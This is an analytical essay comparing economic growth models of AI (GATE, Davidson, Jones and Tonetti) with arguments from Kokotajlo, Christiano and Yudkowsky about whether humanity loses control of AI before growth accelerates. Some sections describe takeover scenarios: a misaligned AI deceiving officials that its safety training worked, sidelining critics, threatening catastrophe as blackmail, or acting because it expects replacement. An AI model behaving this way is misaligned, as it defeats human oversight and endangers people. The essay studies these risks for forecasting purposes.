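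Investors in GATE may believe that automation could stall, but in every simulation it eventually reaches 100 percent. Adding investor uncertainty to the model therefore represents cautious investors in a world where AI succeeds. It does not show what would happen if progress stopped at 30 percent.

The default simulation's timing is also implausible. It puts AI investment at $25 trillion in 2025, about 24 percent of world output, compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centre project. It projects growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Adding the first two frictions cuts initial investment to about 15 percent of world output, still many times the real figure.

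This affects growth as well as the dates. Growth at 30 percent automation is so high in the simulation partly because investors have paid for an enormous number of digital workers. An economy that invested a tenth as much would probably get less growth from AI of the same ability. However, GATE leaves out any effect of AI on research outside chips and algorithms, so it could understate later growth. It also doesn't model physical work separately, although AI has advanced more slowly there.

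### Davidson's takeoff framework

Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy looks at the same period in terms of AI capability. It estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made them a priority.

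At the starting point, automating a fifth of human work is already worth about $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to workers. At the end point, AI could replace all human cognitive work. Davidson believes that by then there would very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity "if it wanted to".

Davidson measures the gap between 20 percent and full automation in "effective compute", the computation used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much as 20 percent automation, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. With human investment alone, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so crossing the gap takes eight years. AI shortens this by helping to design chips and algorithms and by raising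 the output available for investment. In his best-guess simulation, the crossing takes about five years. When he varies the assumptions across their plausible ranges, the median is about three years.

Davidson's simplified model of GDP shows how partial automation could produce fast growth. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running many more AI systems on the automated half could raise output another fourfold, at which point the human tasks limit output. The total gain is between 2-fold and 8-fold. If AI automates 20 percent of tasks, output rises by between 25 percent and 95 percent.

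These are changes in the level of output, and the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. An extra $10 trillion a year adds about 10 percent to a $100 trillion economy. If it arrives over three years, annual growth rises by about 3 percentage points, from 3 percent to a little over 6. That would be unusually fast for the world economy but far below the 19 percent in Christiano's test.

### Dependence on human industry

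AI systems run on chips that wear out, in data centres that need electricity, and people operate the mines, power stations and factories that supply both. An AI that killed or disabled those people would soon lose its hardware. To be secure without them, it would need robots that could run the whole supply chain and build more robots. Such robots would create something close to the self-reproducing economy in Trammell and Korinek's model, so on this argument output should rise greatly before any lasting takeover.

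An AI's dependence on human industry is a serious problem for scenarios in which it kills everyone while the economy still looks ordinary. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently capable AI could bypass human industry by designing molecular-scale machinery. Much of the disagreement is about whether it could do so quickly, without a long period of physical experiment.

The automated supply chain could also be small compared with the world economy. Suppose power, mining and chip production for AI make up 5 percent of world output, and robots triple that production in three years. World output would then rise 10 percent, or about 3 percentage points a year. If the robots replaced the existing workers without producing more, GDP might hardly change.

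The argument is even weaker against a loss of control that leaves people alive and working. Human rulers rely on other people to run their power stations, and those people cooperate because of pay, fear or habit. An AI could rely on people in the same way, or persuade workers that nothing was wrong. Kokotajlo's point of no return requires only that people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk, which could happen while people still staffed every factory.

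### If rules keep AI out of the economy

All of these models assume that people use AI once it becomes profitable. Yudkowsky expects regulation and institutional caution to prevent that. He argues that even if AI could design a vaccine in an hour, people can already design one in a day, so design isn't what delays vaccination. Self-driving software is of little economic use if officials won't allow the cars on the road. He expects world GDP to stay on trend until an AI powerful enough to get around the rules abruptly ends the world.

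Davidson's simplified formula implies that if rules confined AI to a tenth of all tasks, the total gain in output would be at most 37 percent, however capable the systems became. That gain alone could not double world output in four years.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short forum post, objects to Christiano's test because governments might keep very strong AI tools from changing housing or medicine while those tools could still be used for AI safety research. A comment under *Heretical thoughts on AI* distinguishes a slow takeoff with economic consequences from one without them, and Christiano's test identifies only the first kind. In a heavily regulated world, AI could improve gradually for a decade, with plenty of warning for anyone watching its abilities, and the test would still classify the takeoff as fast. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric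 for timelines and takeoff speeds*, also rejects growth as a measure of takeoff speed, for reasons beyond regulation.

Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously as an obstacle to explosive growth, but they doubt that it would last. Keeping growth down would generally require all major countries to keep coordinating, even as the rewards for abandoning the restrictions grew and training AI became cheaper. This is a good reason to expect growth to accelerate eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect it to accelerate first, because even a delay of a few years could be enough to reverse the order.

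### What the models imply about order

Standard growth models usually predict that if AI can do most human work and people deploy it, the world economy will grow much faster than it ever has, and *GATE* suggests that this could begin well before AI can do everything. But none of the models includes a point of no return. In *GATE*, a benevolent planner chooses all investment to maximise household consumption, so people's interests direct the economy throughout. Potlogea and Ho add that AI cannot improve itself rapidly in their model without the whole economy growing at an absurd rate. The simulation therefore rules out by assumption one of the main ways in which people could lose control before growth rises, so it can't be evidence against that possibility, which depends on a separate dispute about whether AI research could be automated first.

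Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which growth accelerates but growth data would show little sign of it beforehand. It might be possible to build robots that can do all human work, but only at a higher cost than human labour, so nobody would build them and growth would look normal. Once wages rose enough to make the robots worth building, people would invest their savings in them and growth would speed up.

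Davidson's framework comes closest to comparing the two events, because its end point is a level of AI that could probably disempower humanity. But he warns that it cannot predict when an AI becomes superhuman at deception, and that it leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it. Those delays largely determine which event comes first. His median estimate is that the end point comes three years after AI capable of 20 percent automation. In that case, the automation would affect output a year before the end point if deployment took two years, and a year after it if deployment took four.

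Davidson's simulations vary widely around that median. In a tenth of them, the whole transition takes less than 0.8 years, which is shorter than the year a motivated organisation has to adapt under the definition of "readily". In another tenth, it takes more than 12.5 years, so growth could accelerate first even if companies needed a decade to put AI to use.

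## The view that the point of no return comes first

Kokotajlo bases his argument on the deployment delay that Davidson's simulations leave out. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people could well lose the ability to steer AI before world economic growth rises noticeably (to something like 9 percent a year). He is arguing mainly against Christiano, who calls output growth "a good barometer for other transformative effects", including large military advantages, in a passage quoted under *Heretical thoughts on AI*.

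### Two abilities and two delays

Kokotajlo doubts that space mining, fusion power or 3D printing could push the world economy into much faster growth within twenty years, which leaves AI as the only likely cause. He concludes that growth will accelerate some time after AI gains the abilities that make it possible, so he distrusts forecasts that date transformative AI by extrapolating GDP. In the median projection of one such model, by David Roodman, world output reaches infinity in 2047, which Kokotajlo converts into transformative AI in 2037. He compares the method to predicting fossil fuel use from trends in global temperature.

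The point of no return would also be an effect of AI, but it might require different abilities and follow them after a different delay. The order then depends on two sums:

year growth accelerates = year AI can raise growth + years until it does

year of the point of no return = year AI can cause it + years until it does

Suppose AI able to raise growth arrives in 2028 and companies need four years to put it to work, so growth accelerates in 2032. AI able to take over arrives in 2029, and the point of no return comes a year later, in 2030. People then lose control two years before growth accelerates, even though the AI able to raise growth arrived first. The table changes one assumption at a time.

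| Assumption | Growth accelerates | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2028 + 4 = 2032 | 2029 + 1 = 2030 |
| Companies deploy AI within a year | 2028 + 1 = 2029 | 2029 + 1 = 2030 |
| AI able to take over arrives in 2032 | 2028 + 4 = 2032 | 2032 + 1 = 2033 |
| Taking control needs three years | 2028 + 4 = 2032 | 2029 + 3 = 2032 |

Christiano's main reply is, in effect, that the growth delay will be shorter. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies can deploy each generation and speed up the economy before a substantially better one exists.

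Kokotajlo says that anyone who expects the two events to arrive together has to show that the abilities needed for each are closely related and the delays similar. He adds that "variance and uncertainty are on my side". Uncertainty does count against the claim that the dates coincide, but it doesn't by itself favour either order. Suppose the gap between the two dates follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of three years. The events then have a 26 percent chance of falling within a year of each other, and each has a 37 percent chance of coming more than a year before the other. GDP could therefore be a poor guide to when the point of no return arrives. To show that the point of no return will probably come first, Kokotajlo needs reasons to think that gaining control is easier or quicker than raising world growth.

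### Routes that need misaligned AI

Some of those reasons involve misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The skills that matter for power and for the economy might all be closely related. AI would then quickly go from being unable to do anything important to doing everything well and cheaply, and a misaligned system could take control before companies had reorganised around AI. Growth would probably accelerate shortly afterwards, too late to serve as a warning.

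A misaligned AI might also win a political or military struggle without being good at everything. Kokotajlo suggests that political or military skills could be easier to develop than the skills needed to speed up the whole world economy. They could also take effect sooner, because seizing power doesn't require new factories in every industry. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, but Kokotajlo admits that wars often last longer, so the example shows only that a quick conquest is possible. He suspects that political takeovers can be faster than wars.

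The AI also doesn't have to govern anyone if it can neutralise the people who might stop it, because it can then take its time over the rest. In 2020 Kokotajlo described those people as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. An AI that was misaligned because its safety training had failed would only have to persuade officials that the training had worked, which prominent people would presumably already be saying. Rival misaligned AIs might all help to sideline the critics, much as European empires kept conquering other peoples while fighting each other.

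The opposition has grown since then. *We Must Act Now* has Nobel laureates behind it, so an AI would have more influential people to win over or discredit than Kokotajlo imagined. But a public warning doesn't give anyone the power to stop a project.

The loss of control could even come before anyone deployed the dangerous system. In his October 2020 companion essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo imagines a superhuman AI that its developers still keep isolated. Nobody knows how to make it safe, other projects will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Conquest might take years from that point, but people could no longer prevent it. He wrote the essay partly for people choosing careers, since a plan that takes eight years to have an effect can't reduce the risk if the point of no return is five years away. He quotes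 the philosopher Toby Ord, who also recommends focusing on the time when people can still act and uses the delayed effects of climate change as an example.

### Routes that need only people

People could also cause a point of no return with AI that has no goals of its own. Kokotajlo imagines a large company or government project that dismisses the risks and uses its latest AI to win the public argument about them. The tools would work as their owners wanted, and the harm would come later, after the project had silenced the people who might have objected and built something more dangerous.

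AI could damage public reasoning without anyone intending it. In the companion essay, Kokotajlo describes a world in which AI is good at persuasion but not very capable otherwise. Rich political factions use it until every issue is tribal, and governments and AI companies can no longer take warnings seriously. GDP might hardly change, because better propaganda mostly moves support from one side to another.

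Another of his examples in that essay is closer to Christiano's picture. Weak AI systems spread through the economy and begin to speed it up, and the profits create so much opposition to regulation that nobody can slow development down. In this case, early growth helps cause the loss of control. Whether GDP would give a warning depends on how large the profits have to be to create that much opposition, and an industry can become politically powerful while it is still a small part of world output.

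A catastrophe might also be easier to cause than an acceleration in growth. Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or its future prospects, while none could accelerate world growth. AI could increase that number by spreading the means to build weapons of mass destruction, which people might then use deliberately or by accident. A misaligned AI could also threaten catastrophe as blackmail, or cause one because it expected its developers to replace it. The comparison with growth is of limited help, because actors need a motive as well as the means. Governments with nuclear weapons have mostly had strong reasons not to use them, whereas thousands of companies would raise output as soon as they could profit from it.

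### What could hold growth back

AI could become dangerous before it becomes economically important, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Kokotajlo suggests that one very capable AI costing a million dollars a day might be worth paying for if it directed a political faction from behind the scenes, though nobody would use it for ordinary office work.

In one of his scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. If a comparable worker costs $40 an hour, the AI is 250 times as expensive. If its price halved every year, it would take about eight years to match the worker's. Throughout those years, the AI could advise a government or plan a coup.

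It could also do profitable work in finance or chip design, but this might add little to world output. A thousand systems that each produced a million dollars of output a day would add about $365 billion a year, or less than 0.4 percent of a $100 trillion world economy.

Governments could also keep the technology to themselves. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which most good AI research is not for sale, so growth stays low even though AI could raise it. Christiano finds this hard to picture, because a country that hoarded its AI would need a very large lead to stay ahead of a rival that used AI to grow its whole economy. Another commenter replied that extra money might not buy much progress if the best researchers were committed to their own projects and other AI developers had already taken most of the world's new chips. Selling a system might also show competitors how it worked.

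Rapid progress in research tools could have a similar effect without secrecy. Suppose a tool that can raise growth appears in 2028 and takes four years to do so, while a better tool appears every year. The 2030 version might be dangerous within six months of its release. The point of no return would then come in 2030, while the economy was still adapting to the 2028 tool.

High prices, secrecy and fast research lengthen the delay before AI accelerates GDP growth, but they don't take control away from anyone. Misaligned AI or people misusing AI would still have to cause the point of no return.

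### Whether strategic skills arrive together

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also sketches a dilemma. If the strategically important skills arrive together, AI improves so fast that GDP is useless as a measure. If they arrive separately, the skills that accelerate the economy could come before or after the ones that cause a point of no return. Kokotajlo concludes that, either way, growth is a poor proxy for what forecasters care about.

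The dilemma is an effective objection to the assumption that GDP must track danger, but it omits the case Christiano has in mind, in which AI usually gains profitable skills before it gains the skills to seize power. Companies spend heavily on making AI useful to paying customers and much less on making it good at seizing power. If that effort brings profitable skills several years earlier, growth can be a good warning even though the two kinds of skill are quite different.

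AI might also become dangerous before it accelerates GDP. Persuasion and strategic planning are mostly mental work that AI can practise through text, while much of the economy requires moving physical objects. The dilemma allows either order, so anyone using it to show that danger comes first has to argue about specific skills in this way.

### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo cites European expansion as a case in which control shifted before growth rose. By 1700, he writes, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth sped up markedly only around 1850. It was unclear in the year 1000 which culture, if any, would dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and people outside Europe could do little to change the outcome.

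Christiano once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replies that a faster version of that history would include something like the colonial conquests before growth noticeably accelerated. Maddison's world averages fit Kokotajlo's account, since growth stayed very slow until 1820.

Christiano objected in the comments that growth was already unusual in the countries that mattered. He used population figures from the Maddison Project, since population roughly tracks output when living standards change slowly.

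| Population growth a year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World (less certain) | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14 percent a year was fast for the time. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while the usual rough estimates are nearer 50-fold. So an observer with British data could have noticed a change well before the Industrial Revolution.

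Kokotajlo accepts that the leading countries' GDP is the better gauge. But he replied that, from the world GDP figures he had, an observer would not have suspected a new and faster kind of growth until 1700, by which time the outcome was already settled.

Christiano then translated the episode to modern speeds. In his version, American output doubles in 15 years, about the fastest it ever has, and then again in 7. An observer wouldn't say that growth had entered a new phase until the end of the 7-year doubling. Christiano said that such a future wouldn't surprise him, and that the two of them might not disagree about much. Kokotajlo replied that he also took seriously both faster scenarios and ones in which control and growth diverge more, but that the history supported the second kind less than he had thought.

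The country figures still support part of Kokotajlo's case. Spain conquered Mexico and the Philippines, yet its population growth barely changed between the two earlier periods, so anyone watching Spain alone would have seen little warning. However, Europeans took about two centuries to gain the position Kokotajlo describes, and the quick conquest of Mexico was only one step in that process. He also warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since it is unclear what in that history would correspond to a misaligned AI.

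### Five features to watch instead of GDP

If growth is a poor guide to the speed of takeoff, forecasters need another one. Kokotajlo would look at the "crucial period" leading up to the first major potential point of no return caused by AI, and call takeoff slower to the extent that this period has five features:

- Smaller failures happen before any catastrophic one, and people can learn from them. He calls these warning shots.
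- The important AI systems are diverse, as opposed to being adjusted copies of one model that could all fail in the same way.
- Many more people are very worried about the risk.
- Progress is spread across many projects instead of a few.
- The world has become strange, with important events happening quickly and new technology upsetting earlier expectations.

These features can come apart from Christiano's doubling test, and Kokotajlo gives a scenario for each direction.

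In one scenario, companies invent technology that could raise growth several years before anyone builds an AI able to take over. Warning shots are frequent, many projects compete, and alarm is widespread. But products take years to spread, while the dangerous AI needs only to neutralise its opponents, so people lose control while growth is still 3 percent a year. Growth later jumps to 300 percent a year without first spending time around 30 percent. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though it is slow by the five features.

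In the other, a government joins with a leading technology company and takes over the country's main computing centres. They build the human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour, and it soon outmanoeuvres the people who might stop it. Its price and the restrictions on its use then hold back the economy, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. That growth pattern meets the test for a slow takeoff, even though people lose control suddenly.

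Kokotajlo's features are closer to what people preparing for AI need to know, but much harder to measure. Two observers could disagree about whether an incident was a warning shot, or how much alarm is enough, and he accepts that his definition has no precise criteria. Readers' suggestions, such as how willing the people involved are to cooperate, also convinced him that his list was incomplete. When one reader asked about the share prices of AI companies, he said they were a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one.

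### Yudkowsky's sudden end

Yudkowsky also expects the point of no return to come first, but much more abruptly. In a September 2021 discussion with Christiano, he says he expects growth to continue at about 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. Christiano points out that world growth was nearer 3 or 4 percent, though the exact rate matters little to Yudkowsky's argument.

Besides pointing to the regulatory barriers described earlier, he argues that world GDP tends to return to its trend after a shock. An AI that built its own molecular machinery could leave the trend entirely, because it would no longer depend on the companies and institutions that normally keep growth steady.

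He also expects AI's ability to improve itself to have a threshold, which he compares to that of a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, a thousand neutrons shrink to about 7 after 5,000 generations. At 1.001 times, they grow to about 148,000. In the same way, an AI slightly too weak to keep improving itself might have little effect on the economy, while a slightly stronger one could become overwhelmingly capable.

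Christiano replies that years before any system can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one will be able to do it in a month, and that one will take off first. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. That is very fast, but it would leave people some time to observe the acceleration.

The two also disagree about where the decisive system will come from. Yudkowsky expects a research prototype, possibly one outside the main area of investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was. The AI industry could then earn a trillion dollars without having sold anything closely similar to the system that ended the world. Christiano answers that small teams make sudden leaps mostly in fields where little has been spent, and that by then the industry will have invested trillions. He concedes that he would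 move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano thinks some governments might refuse to let AI help produce things like factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment, but that it is unlikely all of them would. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about coordination between countries, this doesn't establish how long regulation could delay growth.

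Christiano and Yudkowsky considered a bet on whether world output would grow 10 percent in some year before the catastrophe, which Christiano thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said his view didn't strictly rule out 10 percent growth, but he would count it in Christiano's favour if AI had clearly caused it. The bet is obviously flawed because Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended. Ordinary growth until then fits his view, but it also fits Christiano's as long as powerful AI is some way off.

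In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) chart five paths for world GDP per person up to 2050, including modest growth, an intelligence explosion and extinction. They derived the paths from other people's studies, so the chart shows how widely opinions differ but doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction.

### How likely this order is

Kokotajlo later asked Christiano how likely he thought the main scenarios were. Christiano gave the following figures, warning that he had made them up on the spot.

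| What would have to happen | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| World output starts to double in one year before it has finished doubling in four | 25% |
| AI lets a small group take over the world before it can accelerate growth, or with less delay | 10% |
| Before growth accelerates, AI and other advances let many people make weapons of mass destruction | 5% |
| Leading projects hoard their technology and still stay ahead | 5% |
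| At some time before growth accelerates, AI makes influential people's beliefs worse on balance | 50% |

Christiano thought that in most of these cases the point of no return wouldn't necessarily come first. For example, influential people could believe more false things for a year and still keep control. Leaving out that last row, the chance that at least one of the others happens is between 25 and 45 percent, depending on how much they overlap. This supports Kokotajlo's point that several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. Yet Christiano still thought no reasonable definition made the point of no return very likely to precede a significant acceleration.

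Part of their disagreement is about how to define the point of no return. Christiano says the date depends on who is supposed to be able to turn back, and by what means. If nobody makes any special effort, the outcome might have been inevitable long before advanced AI. If people could respond with unprecedented political will, he thinks the world would most likely see growth of more than 100 percent a year before it was too late.

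In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo stands by it. He had called it "reasonably likely" that the point of no return would come before growth noticeably accelerated, and now says it probably will. He also thinks most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where the point of no return comes first. He reports that Christiano remained unconvinced and says he would like to see more good objections.

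Kokotajlo gave another reason in a discussion in late 2021. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, Christiano's slow takeoff implies that world output should double during 2029, after already doubling over the four years from 2025 to 2028. Kokotajlo saw no sign of such growth coming, so the early date and the slow takeoff can't easily both be right. He mostly gave up the slow takeoff, and by his account Christiano and Cotra mostly gave up the early date.

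The IMF puts growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent for 2026, so output would have to grow about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028 to complete the doubling on time. This gives anyone who is confident on other grounds that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 a strong reason to expect it before growth takes off. Others can take the same figures as a sign that human-level AI is further away.

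In an interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo still expected the point of no return soon and argued that AGI could arrive by 2029. *AI 2027*, a scenario he and colleagues published earlier that year, describes AGI in 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. If AGI took four years to raise growth, growth would accelerate in 2031, after the takeover. If it took one year, growth would accelerate in 2028, two years before the takeover, but by then people might already be unable to prevent it.

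## The view that growth will rise only modestly for a decade or more

Kokotajlo's dates depend on how long AGI would take to raise growth, and the examples above used delays of one and four years. Many economists expect a much longer delay. They accept that AI may soon be able to do a great deal of human work, but think growth in rich countries will stay near 2 percent a year, or perhaps double, over the next ten to fifteen years. Their reasons mostly concern the economy, so faster progress in AI does little to change their minds.

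### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), two economists who are optimistic about AI, give one of the clearest statements of this view in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They say that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue, but call growth above 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, though they say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they aren't making a forecast.

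Moll and Imas are responding to people in the AI industry. Amodei has said AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, though two doublings within the decade would need only about 15 percent a year.

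Moll and Imas suggest that people first ask how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten. This exercise helps people notice what a growth rate implies before they quote it. But what people find plausible isn't evidence about how the economy will grow, since few people in 1800 would have found today's living standards plausible.

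Their main argument begins with a concession. Standard growth theory allows AI to cause double-digit growth, and they say it is easy to produce an explosion in a textbook model by plugging in innocent-looking numbers. But they think such models assume five things, all of which would have to be true:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce. Spending could instead move to messy jobs, to services that people want from another person, or to goods that need scarce physical inputs.
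- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending matters because GDP growth is roughly the average of each good's growth in output, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose output of automated goods grows 20 percent a year and output of everything else grows 1 percent. If people spend half their money on automated goods, the economy grows 10.5 percent. As those goods get cheaper, their share of spending could fall to a tenth, and the economy would grow only 2.9 percent, even though the machines were improving as fast as before.

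If each of the five assumptions independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be 17 percent. But they aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would also make fast automation elsewhere more likely. Explosive technology growth also isn't strictly necessary, since growth reached 30 percent with no new inventions in the simple model of machines that build machines.

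Moll and Imas have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15 percent every year through 2033. That is a weaker claim than the one they defend in the essay. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, they would win the bet, even though they call growth that high extremely unlikely.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

A bottleneck is a task or good that improves slowly and so limits total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model the American economy around such tasks, which they call "weak links". They assume that production needs many different tasks and that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily tasks can replace each other. When it is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks gives only finite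 output.

If tasks that account for a fraction s of all costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. At an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1 / (1 − s). Tasks then combine in the same way as the stages of a journey combine into an average speed. A traveller who covers half the distance instantly still needs the usual time for the other half, so her average speed only doubles. Covering that half ten times as fast would already have raised her average speed 1.8-fold, so most of the gain comes long before the task is free.

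The table applies the formula to several shares. The growth columns show growth beyond what would have happened anyway, assuming the gain arrives evenly over ten years.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Extra growth a year | Output, elasticity 0.3 | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.02 times | 0.2% | 1.01 times | 0.1% |
| One third (half of all paid work) | 1.5 times | 4.1% | 1.19 times | 1.8% |
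| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% | 1.35 times | 3.0% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 2.7 times | 10% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 7.2 times | 22% |

Jones and Tonetti use the one-third case to represent AI that does half of all paid work, roughly the share people can do at a computer, with infinite productivity. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, this raises GDP by less than 20 percent. The big gains come only when AI has taken over nearly everything. At an elasticity of one half, raising AI's share from 50 to 90 percent multiplies output by five, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by ten.

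These gains are also one-off. Once half the tasks have become free, output has doubled, and growth falls back to the rate at which the remaining tasks improve. If this doubling took twenty years, it would add only 3.5 percent a year to growth.

Holding everything else fixed may understate the gains, because people who used to do the free tasks could move to the others, as Davidson's formula assumes. If they were all just as good at the remaining work, output would quadruple rather than double, which over a decade means growth of about 15 percent a year. In practice, many accountants would make poor electricians, at least for some years, so the likely gain is somewhere between doubling and quadrupling.

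The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is uncertain. If tasks that make up a third of costs became free, GDP would more than triple at an elasticity of 0.75, while at 1 or more, making any task free would raise output without limit. Jones and Tonetti rely partly on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, including one of about 0.4 to 0.5. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 for the elasticity between kinds of work and reports that published estimates range from below one to above one.

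Computing is a real example of a nearly free input. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk based on Jones (2026), Jones points out that a pocket device has about 100 million times as many transistors as a person could carry in the early 1970s. Yet information technology's share of American GDP is still only a few percent, because prices have fallen about as fast as use has grown. This fits a low elasticity. But computing is only one input, and it couldn't do most of the tasks that people did, whereas AI might.

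### What Jones and Tonetti find when they run the model

Jones and Tonetti first apply their model to the past and estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation therefore comes from moving tasks from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred.

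The weakest part of this history is the share of tasks that machines did in each period. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate when firms had automated them, which they call a "heroic measurement". It estimated that machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and four-fifths in 2023. If automation went half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

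They then simulate a future in which automation raises output, part of that output pays for research, and research makes further automation possible, so growth speeds up. In one version, machines continue to improve as they have across American business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
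|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2040 | A little over 2% | Nearly 10% |
| Later path | 2.5% by 2075 | Infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

The second version uses the same low elasticity, so it shows that bottlenecks don't keep growth below 10 percent forever in this model. Jones reports a later run in which the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. However, the fast case already has growth above 4 percent in 2020 and 6 percent in 2030, while the IMF expects 2.3 percent for the United States in 2026, so if the economy does follow that path, it will do so later than in the model.

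Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the model's projections for the distant future. A single number in the model measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and if it is above 1, growth explodes. In the March 2026 version, the number is 0.95 if past patterns continue, and growth rises slowly towards 19 percent a year over centuries. In a January version with an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti found 1.40, which implies an explosion. The two versions hardly differ over the next few decades. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend in the March version and 19 percent above it in the January one.

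It would also be hard to tell from growth figures which future was coming. Jones and Tonetti simulate cases in which machines eventually do every task, cases in which 3 percent of tasks always need people, and cases in between. If past patterns continue, income follows nearly the same path in all of these cases for 75 years.

A stronger effect of AI on research could change the next few decades. The model in the January version already included automated research in line with history. Adding a one-time rise of 25 percent in research productivity raised the gain after twenty years from 4 percent to 22 percent. Even the larger gain amounts to only about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year, and the historical data don't show that 25 percent is the right figure for AI.

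Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak that year, accepts much of the model but rejects its pace. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and predicts that by about 2030 AI and robots will outdo people at every task that growth requires. On that assumption, it expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The objection is partly right, since growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines take over the last tasks. But the elasticity would still matter if energy or minerals became the scarce input, and the post expects energy to limit growth after 2030. The main disagreement is about robots. Jones and Tonetti think people may go on rewiring old buildings and caring for patients with dementia for several decades, and neither side can settle that with data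 on past automation.

### Electric motors, computers and the productivity J-curve

Bottlenecks would limit growth even if every firm adopted AI at once. Economists who study earlier technologies add that adoption will take time, because firms have to change how they work to use a new technology well.

Steam-powered factories ran their machines by belts from one central shaft, turned by one engine. Early electric motors often just replaced the engine, which brought only a modest gain. The gain was large when factories gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work. survival8 (2026), a technology blog, describes this reorganisation and notes that computers likewise needed complementary inventions such as spreadsheets and databases. Owners with a working steam factory had little reason to rebuild it until it wore out. The economic historian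 Paul David estimated that electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and more than half of it twenty years later, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s.

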